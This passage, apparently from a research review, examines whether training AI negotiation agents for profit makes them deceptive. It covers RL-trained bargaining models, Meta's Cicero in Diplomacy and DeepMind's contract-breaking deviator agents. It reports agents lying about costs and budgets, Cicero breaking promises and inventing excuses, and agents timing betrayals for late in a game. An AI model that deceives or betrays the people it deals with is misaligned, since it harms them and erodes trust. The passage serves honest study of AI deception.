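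The untrained partner's scores roughly show how much honesty ratings can change without training. When only the buyer was trained, the seller's honesty score fell by about 0.1 in some conditions, a noticeable drop but much smaller than those in the trained agents.

The CISPO seller closed its deals at an average price slightly above the buyer's reservation price, so the buyer would have done better on the open market. A trade happens only when the bid is at least as high as the ask, and the price is the midpoint of the two, so the buyer must have bid above its reservation price in some of these deals. A competent buyer would not do that, whatever false claims the seller made about its costs. Part of the profit therefore came from the untrained Qwen3-8B's weakness as a buyer. The aggressive pricing also reduced the share of negotiations ending in a deal, by 13 percentage points for the GRPO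 seller and 28 for the CISPO seller.

When the researchers tested the same agents on items worth up to $10,000, prices moved in the same direction as they had for cheap goods, and informed agents' honesty again fell in every price range.

The researchers also trained a single model to play both buyer and seller against itself. The buyer's credulity towards the seller rose by about 0.15 when neither side knew the other's price. The seller's honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO, while the buyer's honesty changed much less. Prices moved in the seller's favour and fewer deals closed. In one condition, the CISPO-trained pair realised 83% of the possible gains from trade, down from 90% before training. When the same model sold to an untrained buyer, that share fell by 14 percentage points.

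### Did the words earn the profit?

The trained agents also changed their offers, which alone could explain the better prices. To separate the effect of the words from that of the offers, the researchers ran the trained models again with the messages removed. The table gives the average price in the condition each agent trained in. Zero is an even split, positive numbers favour the seller, and the last two columns show the trained agent's gain over the untrained model:

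| Agent | Price with messages | Price without | Gain with messages | Gain without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained buyer | +0.19 | +0.22 | – | – |
| GRPO buyer | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| CISPO buyer | −0.22 | −0.01 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Untrained seller | +0.11 | +0.11 | – | – |
| GRPO seller | +0.44 | +0.47 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| CISPO seller | +0.53 | +0.52 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Without messages, the CISPO buyer kept more than half of its price gain over the untrained buyer, and the GRPO buyer kept all of its gain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues nevertheless conclude that buyer training "exploits the text channel", because the CISPO buyer's advantage almost disappeared without messages. They measure that advantage from an even split, but the untrained buyer did considerably worse than an even split. These figures come from at most 80 negotiations each and cover only those that ended in a deal,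 so small differences mean little.

The GRPO buyer is the clearest case. Its honesty had fallen by 0.35 in this condition, yet its messages made no difference to the price. When both sides knew both reservation prices, however, removing its messages reduced its share of the surplus by about 0.16. The untrained pair's price also moved in the seller's favour, by about 0.09. A buyer cannot deceive a seller about a limit the seller already knows, so the GRPO buyer's messages must have worked in another way, perhaps by sounding firm or by making the goods seem easy to find elsewhere.

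The CISPO seller did need its messages to close deals. Without them, its price stayed the same, but its deal rate fell from 76% to 30%. Its average profit, calculated by multiplying its share of the surplus by the chance of a deal, was about 78% of the surplus with messages and 31% without. An untrained seller that closed every deal would have earned about 61%. When the seller didn't know the buyer's limit, removing its messages reduced its deal rate even more, from 63% to 2.5%.

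A friendly message could be enough to stop a buyer from giving up, so a seller may need to talk but not to lie. The model had also never bargained in silence during training, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the lost deals. A better test would let the trained seller keep talking but replace its false claims with true ones and leave its offers unchanged.

### Hard bargaining can look like dishonesty

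The honesty scores have a related problem, because GPT-5.2, which assigned them, saw the offers as well as the messages. In one example, the untrained model was selling a bag of salt that cost it $4.52 to a buyer who would pay at most $6.17. It promised a fair price, asked for $5.50 and scored 2 for honesty. After joint training with CISPO, the model sent an equally bland message about finding a fair price for both sides, but asked for $7.00. It scored 0, the score for an outright lie about its reservation price, although its opening message made no claim about its costs.

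Calling $7.00 fair is arguably misleading, but an asking price is not a false statement. If the judge often treats a greedy offer as a lie, any training that makes an agent bargain harder will appear to make it less honest. The experiment doesn't show how much of the measured drop in honesty comes from this, but hiding the offers from the judge would help to find out.

The scores also depend on which model judges the negotiations. On a sample of 640 negotiations, GPT-5.2 rated sellers as lying outright in only about 3% of its ratings, compared with 25% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 13% for GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu. GLM 5.2 then scored all 11,760 negotiations behind the paper's honesty results. It ranked the 16 experiments in nearly the same order as GPT-5.2, with a correlation of 0.98, and its scores also showed that training lowered honesty. But both judges were given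 the same instructions and offers, so they could have made the same mistake.

To check the AI judges, one author rated 20 negotiations without seeing the judges' scores. GPT-5.2 gave exactly the same rating as the author 27% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 did so 56% of the time. The researchers had chosen 15 of the 20 because the AI judges disagreed about them, so agreement would probably be higher on a random sample. The author was stricter than all three judges, which suggests GPT-5.2 may have missed some dishonesty. But one person's ratings of 20 negotiations are too little evidence to determine how large the effect of training is.

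The training results also come from a single small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. A larger model that reasons before it replies might lie more skilfully, or might find that aggressive offers work well enough without lying. Every negotiation was a one-off, so the experiment did not test whether a seller that expected to meet the same buyer again would learn to be more honest.

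### Other models trained for profit

Training on profit does not always produce a tougher bargainer. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The models first imitated transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, then practised against GPT-4.1 using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. In about a third of the bargaining problems, no price could benefit both sides, so a good negotiator would sometimes have to walk away.

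Imitation training made the models bargain harder, but reinforcement learning reversed the change. Against GPT-4.1, the smaller model's share of the surplus as a buyer rose from 22% to 41% after imitation, then fell to 20% after reinforcement learning. As a seller, the larger model closed 97% of the possible deals before imitation, 49% after it, and 99% after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reward. An agent could earn up to 1.5 points for well-formed and consistent bargaining and up to 1 point for its share of the surplus. It received zero for profit whether it sensibly walked away or accepted a loss, so closing a deal could never lower its reward.

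That explanation is incomplete, because Miceli-Barone and colleagues also gave no reward for a failed negotiation, and their agents became more aggressive. The practice partner may matter as much as the reward. A weak copy of the trained model is easier to pressure than GPT-4.1, so hard bargaining has more chances to succeed against it. Bergemann and colleagues did not measure honesty, so it is unknown whether their models became more truthful as they became softer.

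In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) obtained a much larger gain with a purer profit reward. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 buyer against an untrained copy of itself. The buyer's reward was its share of the surplus, and it lost a point if it exceeded its budget or broke the format. Unlike Miceli-Barone and colleagues, they did not penalise it for drifting from the original model. Its average reward rose from 0.01 to 0.77. It earned 0.41 against GPT-5.4, a stronger seller it had never trained against.

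The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. Sellers began to refuse, so the buyer became more moderate. Later it lowered its opening offers again without losing deals, which Liu and colleagues attribute to better persuasion.

One published example shows the same negotiation before and after training. The buyer had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer offered $50, then truthfully said that $56 was its maximum, and paid $56. The trained buyer opened at $10 and paid $30 after saying it could "go no higher". This was false, and in its private notes from the same turn, the model described the seller's latest price of $35 as within its budget.

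The seller wrote in its private notes that the buyer had capped its offer, so the lie probably affected the seller's decision to accept. But the seller had already come down to $35, so the lie saved the buyer at most $5 of the $26 difference between the two negotiations. Most of the rest came from the $10 opening offer.

The trained buyer opened with nearly the same words and the same price as a sample message in the prompt, in which a buyer who is "tight on budget" offers $10 for an apple. Training may have strengthened a line that the researchers supplied, although one transcript cannot show how often the buyer used it. Liu and colleagues also did not measure honesty.

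Larger models can also learn to win better terms without any obvious need to lie. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 to sell contracts with seven to ten negotiable terms. They tested the sellers against two strong buyers that were not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. On a scale where a failed negotiation scores −0.3 and the best possible contract scores 1, training barely raised the smallest model's score and raised the largest model's by 0.078.

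For the two largest models, about nine tenths of the seller's gain on completed deals came out of the buyer's share. With a higher learning rate, deals were more efficient and only about half of the seller's gain came from the buyer. The largest model trained at the higher rate named specific terms in its first message in nearly every negotiation, compared with about a quarter before training. An ambitious opening proposal could raise a seller's score without any false claim, but Tabacof and Joglekar did not test whether these openings caused the gains, and they did not score honesty.

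The closest thing to a newer test of honesty itself involves customer refunds instead of prices. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that one model deceived customers in 21% of cases before training, 23 to 25% after training that favoured the business, and 17 to 18% after training that favoured honesty. These differences are in the expected direction but small. For one honesty-trained version, the estimated change was a fall of 4 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of 20 to a rise of 12.

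## Cicero: an agent designed to be honest in Diplomacy

Most of the agents described so far had no safeguard against lying. In 2022 a team at Meta tried to build one into an agent for Diplomacy, a board game whose rules allow players to lie. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, presented an agent called Cicero that outscored most of its human opponents while being "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Critics who read its game transcripts found broken promises and plain falsehoods. Cicero is also an unusual test of the idea that reward produces lying, because it learned to talk by imitating people and reinforcement learning shaped only its moves.

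### Seven players and no binding agreements

In Diplomacy, seven players, each controlling a power on a map of Europe, compete for 34 supply centres. Each turn begins with private one-to-one conversations in which players can promise anything, but no agreement is binding, as Meta explains in its guide to the game. All players then submit orders for their armies and fleets simultaneously. Units of equal strength block each other, so a player who wants to advance usually needs a neighbour's unit to support the attack, and learns whether the neighbour kept the bargain only when the orders are revealed. A player who gains 18 centres wins outright.

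Most games of Diplomacy end before anyone wins. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives the scoring rule for the league that Cicero entered. A player's score is the square of their own centre count, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Under this rule, a late betrayal can raise a player's score a lot. For example, a player with 12 centres, facing rivals with 8, 6, 4 and 4, scores 52%. Taking two centres from the player with 8 raises that to 65%.

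### From the board to a message

One part of Cicero chooses moves and another writes messages. The first part relies on a value function, which estimates each player's final score from the position on the board and the most recent moves. Cicero learned this function through self-play (games against copies of itself) that included no conversation. The researchers penalised Cicero for straying too far from human play, because earlier agents that learned only from self-play did badly with human allies. In simulated games against six agents that imitated people, Cicero averaged 32.0% of the score, compared with 25.8% when its value function was learned from human games alone.

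To plan a turn, Cicero first predicts what the other players will do. It starts from an imitation model, trained on human games, which estimates how likely each move is given the board and the conversation. It then shifts those estimates towards moves that pay. The method, called piKL, assumes that each player tries to maximise:

U = u(π) − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the player's strategy, which assigns a probability to each move, and u(π) is the player's expected score under that strategy. τ is the imitation model's prediction, and KL measures how far the strategy departs from it. A larger λ increases the penalty for departing from the prediction. The resulting probability of each move is proportional to τ × exp(Q/λ), where Q is the move's expected score.

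Suppose a player has promised not to attack, and people in that position keep the promise 90% of the time. Attacking would raise the player's expected score by 2 percentage points. The predicted chance of an attack then rises from 10% to about 11% with λ at 0.3, and to 45% with λ at 0.01. Cicero uses a range of λ values when it predicts other players' moves, so it allows for both loyal and opportunistic neighbours.

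Cicero chooses its own move by maximizing u + λ log τ, with λ set at only 0.003. In the same example, keeping the promise is therefore worth 0.003 × ln 9, or about 0.7 percentage points of score. Cicero would break it for any larger gain, and the late betrayal described above gains 13 points. Brown and colleagues say the small term makes Cicero prefer moves that fit its conversations when several moves look about equally good. In a Reddit question session, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero "always tries to maximize its own score", apart from the penalty for playing unlike a human.

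Cicero writes its messages with a language model that has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained to imitate 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games. To tie the messages to Cicero's plans, the researchers made the model write each one from an "intent", a set of moves for Cicero and for the recipient. For the current turn, Cicero's half of the intent is the move it actually plans to make. For the recipient's half, Cicero picks the plausible move that would help Cicero most. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the model might ask for that support.

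### What the "truthful" data did

To teach the language model to follow an intent, the researchers had to label every human message with the moves it implied. They could not use the moves the sender later made, because some senders lied. Suppose England writes that it will support France's move into Belgium and then attacks Belgium itself. Labelling this message with the attack would teach the model to offer support when it was planning to attack.

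The researchers therefore trained a separate model to infer the moves behind a message, using only turns that looked truthful. To select these, they estimated how likely the other player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and dropped the 5% of turns where a complaint was most likely. The resulting model would label England's message with the promised support, whatever England really did. On a test set of 194 messages, its labels contained the right moves 97% of the time, up from 93% without this filtering.

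Park and colleagues write that Meta trained Cicero on the truthful subset, but the supplement shows that Meta used that subset only to train the labelling model. Cicero's language model still learned from liars' messages. Those messages were paired with the moves they promised, so a false offer of support became an example of how to make a sincere one.

Two Diplomacy experts on the team checked unfiltered messages that the model wrote in 126 situations. They judged 93% of the messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% of those from a model that saw the board but had no intents.

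### When an honest message would give away an attack

An agent that bases its messages on its true plan may tell its neighbours which of their territories it is about to attack. The researchers could have avoided this by giving the language model a false intent in such cases. Instead, they gave it the true intent and filtered its messages.

One set of filters detects nonsense and blocked about half of the messages Cicero drafted in its tournament games. Another filter estimates how much less likely a message would make Cicero's planned move seem to someone following the conversation, and blocks the message if the drop is large enough. This was the main protection against messages that misstated the plan. In a test on 1,013 messages, 20 of which did not match the plan, it caught 65% of the mismatches and blocked 24% of the other messages.

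A third filter targets messages that give away Cicero's plans. Cicero drafts eight messages and predicts how the recipient would react to each. It then calculates the score it could expect from its planned move given that reaction. If the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.7 percentage points of score, or by a factor of 1.1, Cicero discards the worst three and chooses at random among the other five. The researchers set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. A draft that announces an attack lets the target defend against it, so it scores badly and will probably be among the three discarded.

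This filter ranks drafts by their effect on the recipient, without checking whether they are true. If one of the eight drafts misstated the plan in Cicero's favour and the previous filter missed it, discarding three others would raise its chance of being sent from one in eight to one in five. This kind of selection was stronger in Facebook's 2017 agents when they planned with rollouts, because they always sent the highest-scoring draft. There is some evidence that such mistakes were rare in Cicero. A Diplomacy expert reviewed five games Cicero played against itself and found no case where the filters had blocked a contradiction that would have helped it.

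Withholding a message can lead to a lie later. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls that when Cicero planned to betray a player or do something that would annoy them, it stopped writing to them because the filter rejected every honest draft. On the next turn it would quite often apologise and say it hadn't seen their message in time. Players often accepted this as an honest mistake and kept working with Cicero, which by then had a much better position.

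The filter in the supplement discards only three drafts out of eight, so it could not have silenced Cicero by itself. The nonsense filters may have removed the rest, since people rarely announce their attacks and the language model had few examples to learn from. Either way, the apology was false, because Cicero had read the message. Zijlstra thinks the apology came from the training data, where people often apologize this way after a silence. This is probably the closest Cicero came to a lie that benefited it, since the silence protected its score and the excuse protected its alliance.

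### Where promises and plans come apart

Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest version. A message that was true when Cicero sent it can therefore be false by the time Cicero submits its orders. The published design has no step for warning the player it misinformed.

Cicero's planning also gave little weight to losing an ally's trust. Its value function took the board and recent moves as input, but not messages. Although its score depended on the whole game, Cicero reasoned about conversation one turn at a time, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it did not model how its messages might affect relationships over a whole game.

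Cicero's promises about later turns are based on even less planning. The planner works out only the current turn, and a model that imitates human intentions fills in the moves after that. The researchers did this to save time, and because the future position is so uncertain that choosing the best later moves matters less. If Cicero promises support next year, it is offering the kind of plan a person might mention at that point in the conversation, but the planner has not checked whether keeping the promise would be worthwhile.

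Brown and colleagues note that Cicero's messages could also lag slightly behind what other players had just told it. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, so the researchers ran Cicero's conversation with each opponent on a separate machine. As a result, a new message from Germany did not interrupt Cicero while it was writing to England.

Players also talk about things that an intent cannot represent, such as their motives, their trust in each other or why they were slow to reply. On these topics, the language model could only imitate human chat. It tended to invent details about a personal life and earlier games, so the researchers blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this.

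Reward could therefore affect Cicero's honesty in two ways, both through the value function it shaped. Cicero used this function to decide when a promise was worth breaking and to rank drafts when a message might leak a plan. But a successful lie did not make the language model more likely to lie again, whereas it could in Facebook's 2017 agents. Cicero's broken promises can fairly be blamed on pursuing a higher score. Its invented excuses came from imitating people, although the filters could affect which ones it sent.

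### The case against Cicero

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. It averaged 25.8% of the score, about twice its opponents' average of 12.4%. Park and colleagues examined the transcripts and reported "numerous examples of deception" that the original paper had not mentioned.

Park and colleagues' main example comes from a game that Cicero, playing France, won with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Cicero planned an invasion of the North Sea with Germany, then promised England that it would help if anyone invaded there. Finally, it told Germany to go ahead and said that England thought it had France's support. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero cannot have changed its mind, because it made the promise to England after planning the attack.

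That conclusion would be hard to avoid if a person had sent these messages, but for Cicero it is only likely. Cicero replanned after every message and ran the two conversations on separate machines. If the promise concerned a later turn, it would have come from the imitation model. The intent behind the message to England would show whether Cicero had a plan to help when it sent the message, but Park and colleagues argue from the messages alone. They define deception by behaviour rather than inner plans, so by their definition England was deceived either way.

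In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone between them free of troops, and soon after suggested to Germany that they attack England. This broke a commitment, but the exchange doesn't show whether Cicero had planned to keep it. In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. The planner does predict other players' attacks, so the reply may have been true. But the language model received only the planned moves, not the reasons for them, and Brown and colleagues list explaining its actions among Cicero's known weaknesses.

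In the last example, Cicero said something plainly false. Its servers went down for ten minutes during a game, and when it returned, a player asked where it had been. Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this reply may have helped by making Cicero seem human. Seeming human did have some value, because in earlier experiments without messages, several players said they had tried to identify the AI so they could attack it. This was one reason the researchers did not tell the league players which games included Cicero. But the language model had not learned this excuse from a reward, and a model that imitates online players would be expected to produce one like it occasionally.

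These examples show that Cicero broke promises and made false statements to people who had reason to rely on them, but not how often it did so. Park and colleagues say that repeated deception helped Cicero win the game as France, but they do not compare Cicero with a more honest agent playing from the same position.

### Meta's defence and Goff's argument for honesty

Meta's team had given its answer before Park and colleagues published. In December 2022, MetaAI_Official wrote on Reddit that Cicero may change its mind and not do what it has discussed, but does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Mike Lewis, who had also led the work on Facebook's 2017 negotiation agents, made the same point on Twitter. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes him describing Cicero as "designed to never intentionally backstab", though "sometimes it changes its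 mind".

The published design supports a narrow version of this defence. Cicero never gives its language model a false account of the move it is planning for the current turn. But its promises are still unreliable, because it will abandon one for a gain of less than a percentage point, as in the example above. A change of mind also doesn't explain Cicero's claims that it had a girlfriend and that it hadn't seen a message.

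Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked on Cicero, made a stronger claim to VICE in 2023. He said that Cicero "performs better when it doesn't lie" and had to overcome the many lies in its training data to play well. The team had worried that more truthful versions would reveal their attacks to the target. Goff said they did, but performance improved even when Cicero announced that it was attacking. He argued that an agent that admits to its attacks is more believable when it promises not to attack. He added that Cicero learned not to volunteer information but would usually answer a direct question honestly.

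If Goff is right, a reward for winning need not favour lying in Diplomacy, because players talk to each other over many turns and remember who misled them. But he gave no figures to support this. His statement that Cicero "learnt" that lies are a poor strategy is also misleading, because its language model received no reward for winning. The researchers labelled the data in a way that made its messages match its plans.

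The simulated games in the supplement do not show the advantage that Goff describes. Against six imitation agents, Cicero scored 32.0% with its intents and filters, and 35.5% when the researchers removed both. Against six copies of Cicero, the scores were almost the same, at 14.3% and 14.5%. Brown and colleagues caution that imitation agents are a poor substitute for people. Friendly players send each other many messages in human games, so the imitation agents had learned to treat talkative players as friendly. A version of Cicero that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4% against them. Removing the filters also let more messages through, which could hide any benefit from honesty.

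### Counting broken promises

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) measured how often Cicero and people broke their word. In its 24 games, two to four people played and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. The human players knew they would face a bot. They labelled each message they sent as the truth, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as the truth or a lie.

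Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so about 14 wins would be expected if all players were equally skilled. Cicero also averaged more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers.

To find broken commitments, the researchers trained a program to extract promised moves from messages and compare them with the final orders. They also counted how often a player adopted a suggested move that had not been in their plan before the conversation:

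| Sender | Recipient | Messages | Messages that broke a commitment | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | Person | 6,960 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Person | Person | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person | Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 13,319 | 0.57% | 7.0% |

By this count, Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other. However, about half of the messages the program flagged were false alarms (a precision of 0.51). The sample that the researchers checked contained only 28 real cases, and the program found 71% of them. Errors that affected Cicero and people equally would not change the comparison. For the difference to disappear, the program's flags would have to be right about twice as often for Cicero as for people.

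The program counted any promised move missing from the final orders, so it could not distinguish a lie from a change of mind. It also missed false offers of alliance, invented excuses and strategic silence, because none of these names a move. The researchers logged Cicero's intents, but they used them to measure persuasion and did not report how often its messages contradicted its plan when it sent them. The low rate therefore supports Meta's description of Cicero as "largely honest" about its moves, but does not rule out the kind of plot that Park and colleagues describe.

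People nevertheless suspected Cicero more than each other. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions are weak evidence of lying, because the players were very poor at spotting lies. People admitted to 45 lies in their messages to each other. The recipients caught five of them and also suspected 157 messages that the senders had not marked as lies.

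Players may have mistaken Cicero's errors for lies. Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), includes a conversation in which Cicero, playing Austria, asks Italy to move to Venice and later objects to the move. A player could easily take that for bad faith. By the end of a game, players could also usually tell which opponents were bots, and they may have trusted a bot less regardless of what it wrote. They marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to other people.

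USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), a university article about the study, quotes a blunter view, that Cicero repeats what players have said before and that this is "not reflective of what it's actually doing". This is reasonable for Cicero's small talk and its promises about later turns, but too strong for its messages about the current turn, which usually matched its plan even when unfiltered.

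### Did talking help Cicero win?

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games with no human players. In each game, three copies of Cicero could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three could write freely, send only messages about moves, or send random messages from old human games. They found no significant difference between these conditions. Copies limited to messages about moves gained 0.2 more supply centres than copies sending random messages, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.9, while playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 supply centres.

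Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy rather than talk. If so, its lies cannot have helped it much. But copies of Cicero are unusually hard to influence. They were the least likely to adopt each other's suggestions, and Brown and colleagues had found that sending Cicero more messages made little difference to the result. Messages mattered much more against imitation agents. Against six such agents, a version of Cicero that neither sent messages nor took account of them scored 10.8%, about a third of the normal version's score.

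People probably fall somewhere in between. Brown and colleagues compared Cicero's final orders in the league games with those it would have given before any conversation that turn. Talking raised the number of successfully coordinated support moves, in which one player's unit helped another's to advance, from about 2.1 to 2.6 per game, compared with 3.5 for the human players. Cicero's messages therefore seem to have won it some cooperation. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed having people play against a version of Cicero that could send only messages about moves, which would help to show how much its conversation contributes. To find out whether lying helps, researchers would also have to vary whether those messages were true.

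## Diplomacy agents that break contracts, and peers that punish them

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind had already run a version of that experiment, with formal contracts in place of conversation. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), they built agents that negotiate in the same way but differ in whether they keep their agreements. A program can check each contract against the orders a player submits, so it is clear whether a player has broken one.

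### Contracts about the next turn

The agents first learned to play a version of Diplomacy without communication, by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. This training gave them a policy for choosing moves and a value function, which Cicero also has. Their value function estimates each player's chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues froze both the policy and the value function, then added a way for the agents to make deals.

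A contract between two players lists the moves each may make on the coming turn, and any other move is a breach. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, players can propose only a peace contract. Neither side may then move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else to do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it, and a player can be at peace with several others at the same time.

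Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract fixes the order for every unit on both sides. Each player can offer one contract to each of the others, then picks one of those it has offered or received. A deal exists only if both players pick the same contract.

An agent proposes peace if simulating the next turn with and without the contract shows that the contract raises its own chance of winning. In Propose-Choose, it must also guess what the other side will accept. It samples promising moves for both players, combines them into candidate contracts, and scores each contract by multiplying the two players' gains over what they could expect without it. Economists call the deal with the highest product the Nash bargaining solution.

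Suppose two players would win 14% and 10% of the time without a deal between them. A contract that raises those chances to 20% and 11% scores 6 × 1 = 6, while one that raises them to 17% and 13% scores 3 × 3 = 9, so the agent prefers the more even contract. The no-deal figures take into account deals that either player could make with someone else.

Negotiators that always kept their contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under the peace protocol.

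### What a breach earns

The Simple Deviator signs contracts like the other agents, but then picks its move as if it had made no deal. It doesn't expect its partner to keep the deal either.

The Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep to the contract, which under Propose-Choose specifies exactly where the partner's units will go. It then simulates the next turn and compares the best move it can find with the best one that respects the contract. If breaking the contract looks even slightly better, it deviates.

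Both deviators beat the honest negotiators, and the Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often as they did. In the bargaining experiments by Lewis and colleagues and by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the effect of dishonesty was hard to separate from the effect of tougher offers. In the Diplomacy games, the Conditional Deviator and its honest rivals share a policy, value function and negotiating method, so its extra wins come from its freedom to break contracts.

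This was easy because its victims, the honest negotiators, had no memory of earlier breaches and would sign a new contract with a player that had just broken the last one. Like the fixed practice partner in Facebook's 2017 experiment, they could not learn to distrust anyone.

The deviators also did not plan their betrayals in advance. They judged each contract as if they would keep it, and the Conditional Deviator considered a breach only after signing. The deviators broke their commitments, but whether they also made false statements is debatable, since they had no plan to break the contracts when they signed them. An agent that proposed contracts in order to break them might have won even more. The researchers wrote the deviators' rules by hand, so although the result shows that breaking contracts helped the agents win, it doesn't show that training would have taught them to do it.

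The Conditional Deviator looks only one turn ahead. Its value function estimates the chance of eventually winning from the board position, but that function comes from agents trained for the silent game. The Deviator therefore cannot account for the possibility that a betrayed player will refuse further deals or take revenge. This limitation did not hurt its results against players who did neither.

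### Shunning and revenge

Kramár and colleagues then gave the honest agents two ways to respond. A Binary Negotiator makes no further deals with a player that has broken a contract with it. A Sanctioning Agent goes further and tries to make that player lose. For the rest of the game, it chooses the moves that maximise:

Vᵢ − α × Vⱼ

Vᵢ is the agent's estimated chance of winning, Vⱼ is the deviator's, and α sets the weight given to revenge. The researchers used α = 1, which makes revenge count as much as winning. The agent also uses this score to decide which contracts to accept from other players, though it keeps any contract it signs.

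Suppose one move would leave the Sanctioning Agent with a 20% chance of winning and the deviator with 25%, and another would leave them with 18% and 15%. An ordinary negotiator would choose the first move. The Sanctioning Agent subtracts the deviator's chance from its own, which gives scores of −5 and +3, so it chooses the second. It gives up two percentage points of its own chances to lower the deviator's by ten.

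Shunning greatly reduced the Conditional Deviator's advantage and in some line-ups reversed it. Sanctions worked better. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent did. The Conditional Deviator was easy to punish, though, because it would break a contract early in the game for a tiny gain and then face hostile neighbours until the end.

### A deviator that waits for its moment

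The researchers built a cleverer deviator, the Learned Deviator, which waits to break its contracts until revenge could do it little harm. They tuned it against six Sanctioning Agents. It keeps all its contracts until two conditions hold on the same turn, and from then on it behaves like the Conditional Deviator.

One condition is that the immediate gain from a breach exceeds a threshold. The other is that the danger of retaliation, ψ, falls below a threshold:

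ψ = min(Vₚ, 1 − Vᵢ − Vₚ)

Here Vᵢ is the deviator's chance of winning after the breach, and Vₚ is that of its strongest contract partner. The remainder, 1 − Vᵢ − Vₚ, is everyone else's combined chance. If the deviator has a 70% chance and its strongest partner has 10%, ψ is 10%, because the partner is too weak to do much. If the deviator has 50% and the partner has 45%, ψ is only 5%, because in a two-way race the partner already has every reason to attack, so the deviator has little goodwill to lose.

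The researchers tried a grid of thresholds, playing over 40,000 games with each combination. These are the results for the strongest settings:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won when it broke a contract | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |

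An equal share of wins in a seven-player game is 14.3%, so an advantage of 1.7% means winning about 14.5% of games. I calculate roughly that chance could produce a gap that small in 40,000 games, and picking the best settings from a grid tends to overstate the advantage. Whether or not the gap is real, dishonesty now added almost nothing to a player's wins, after at least doubling them before. A deviator with a subtler rule than two thresholds might gain more.

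The 53% win rate does not measure how much the Learned Deviator gained by breaking contracts. The agent breaks them when its rivals are weak or when the game has become a two-way race, and it would have won many of those games anyway.

### Why the end of the game stays exposed

The Learned Deviator aimed only to win the current game, yet it kept nearly all its promises. Rewarding an agent for a single episode therefore need not make it habitually dishonest, provided that its peers punish broken contracts while the score can still change.

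Suppose a breach immediately raises a player's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, and the victim's revenge then lowers it by half a point every turn. A breach with forty turns left lowers the player's chance by 15 points overall, while one with six turns left raises it by 2. Harsher revenge shortens the period in which a breach helps the player but cannot eliminate it, because the victim cannot retaliate after the last move.

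In Diplomacy, this period can begin well before the last move. The Learned Deviator broke its agreements with 17 to 19 turns left on average, when its victims could no longer do it much harm. Kramár and colleagues note that human players sometimes do the same, keeping their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game. A one-off price negotiation offers even less protection, since the episode ends when the deal closes.

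Some current language models show the same pattern when they know which round is the last. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the ten-round games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through round nine, but never in round ten. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20% for people in similar experiments.

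The players in these games made no promises, so defecting was not lying. Affonso also ran the newest models only once in each pairing of game and opponent. Still, the difference between the two models shows that an agent may pass up the opportunity to defect in the last round. Training it on points alone would give it a reason to take that opportunity.

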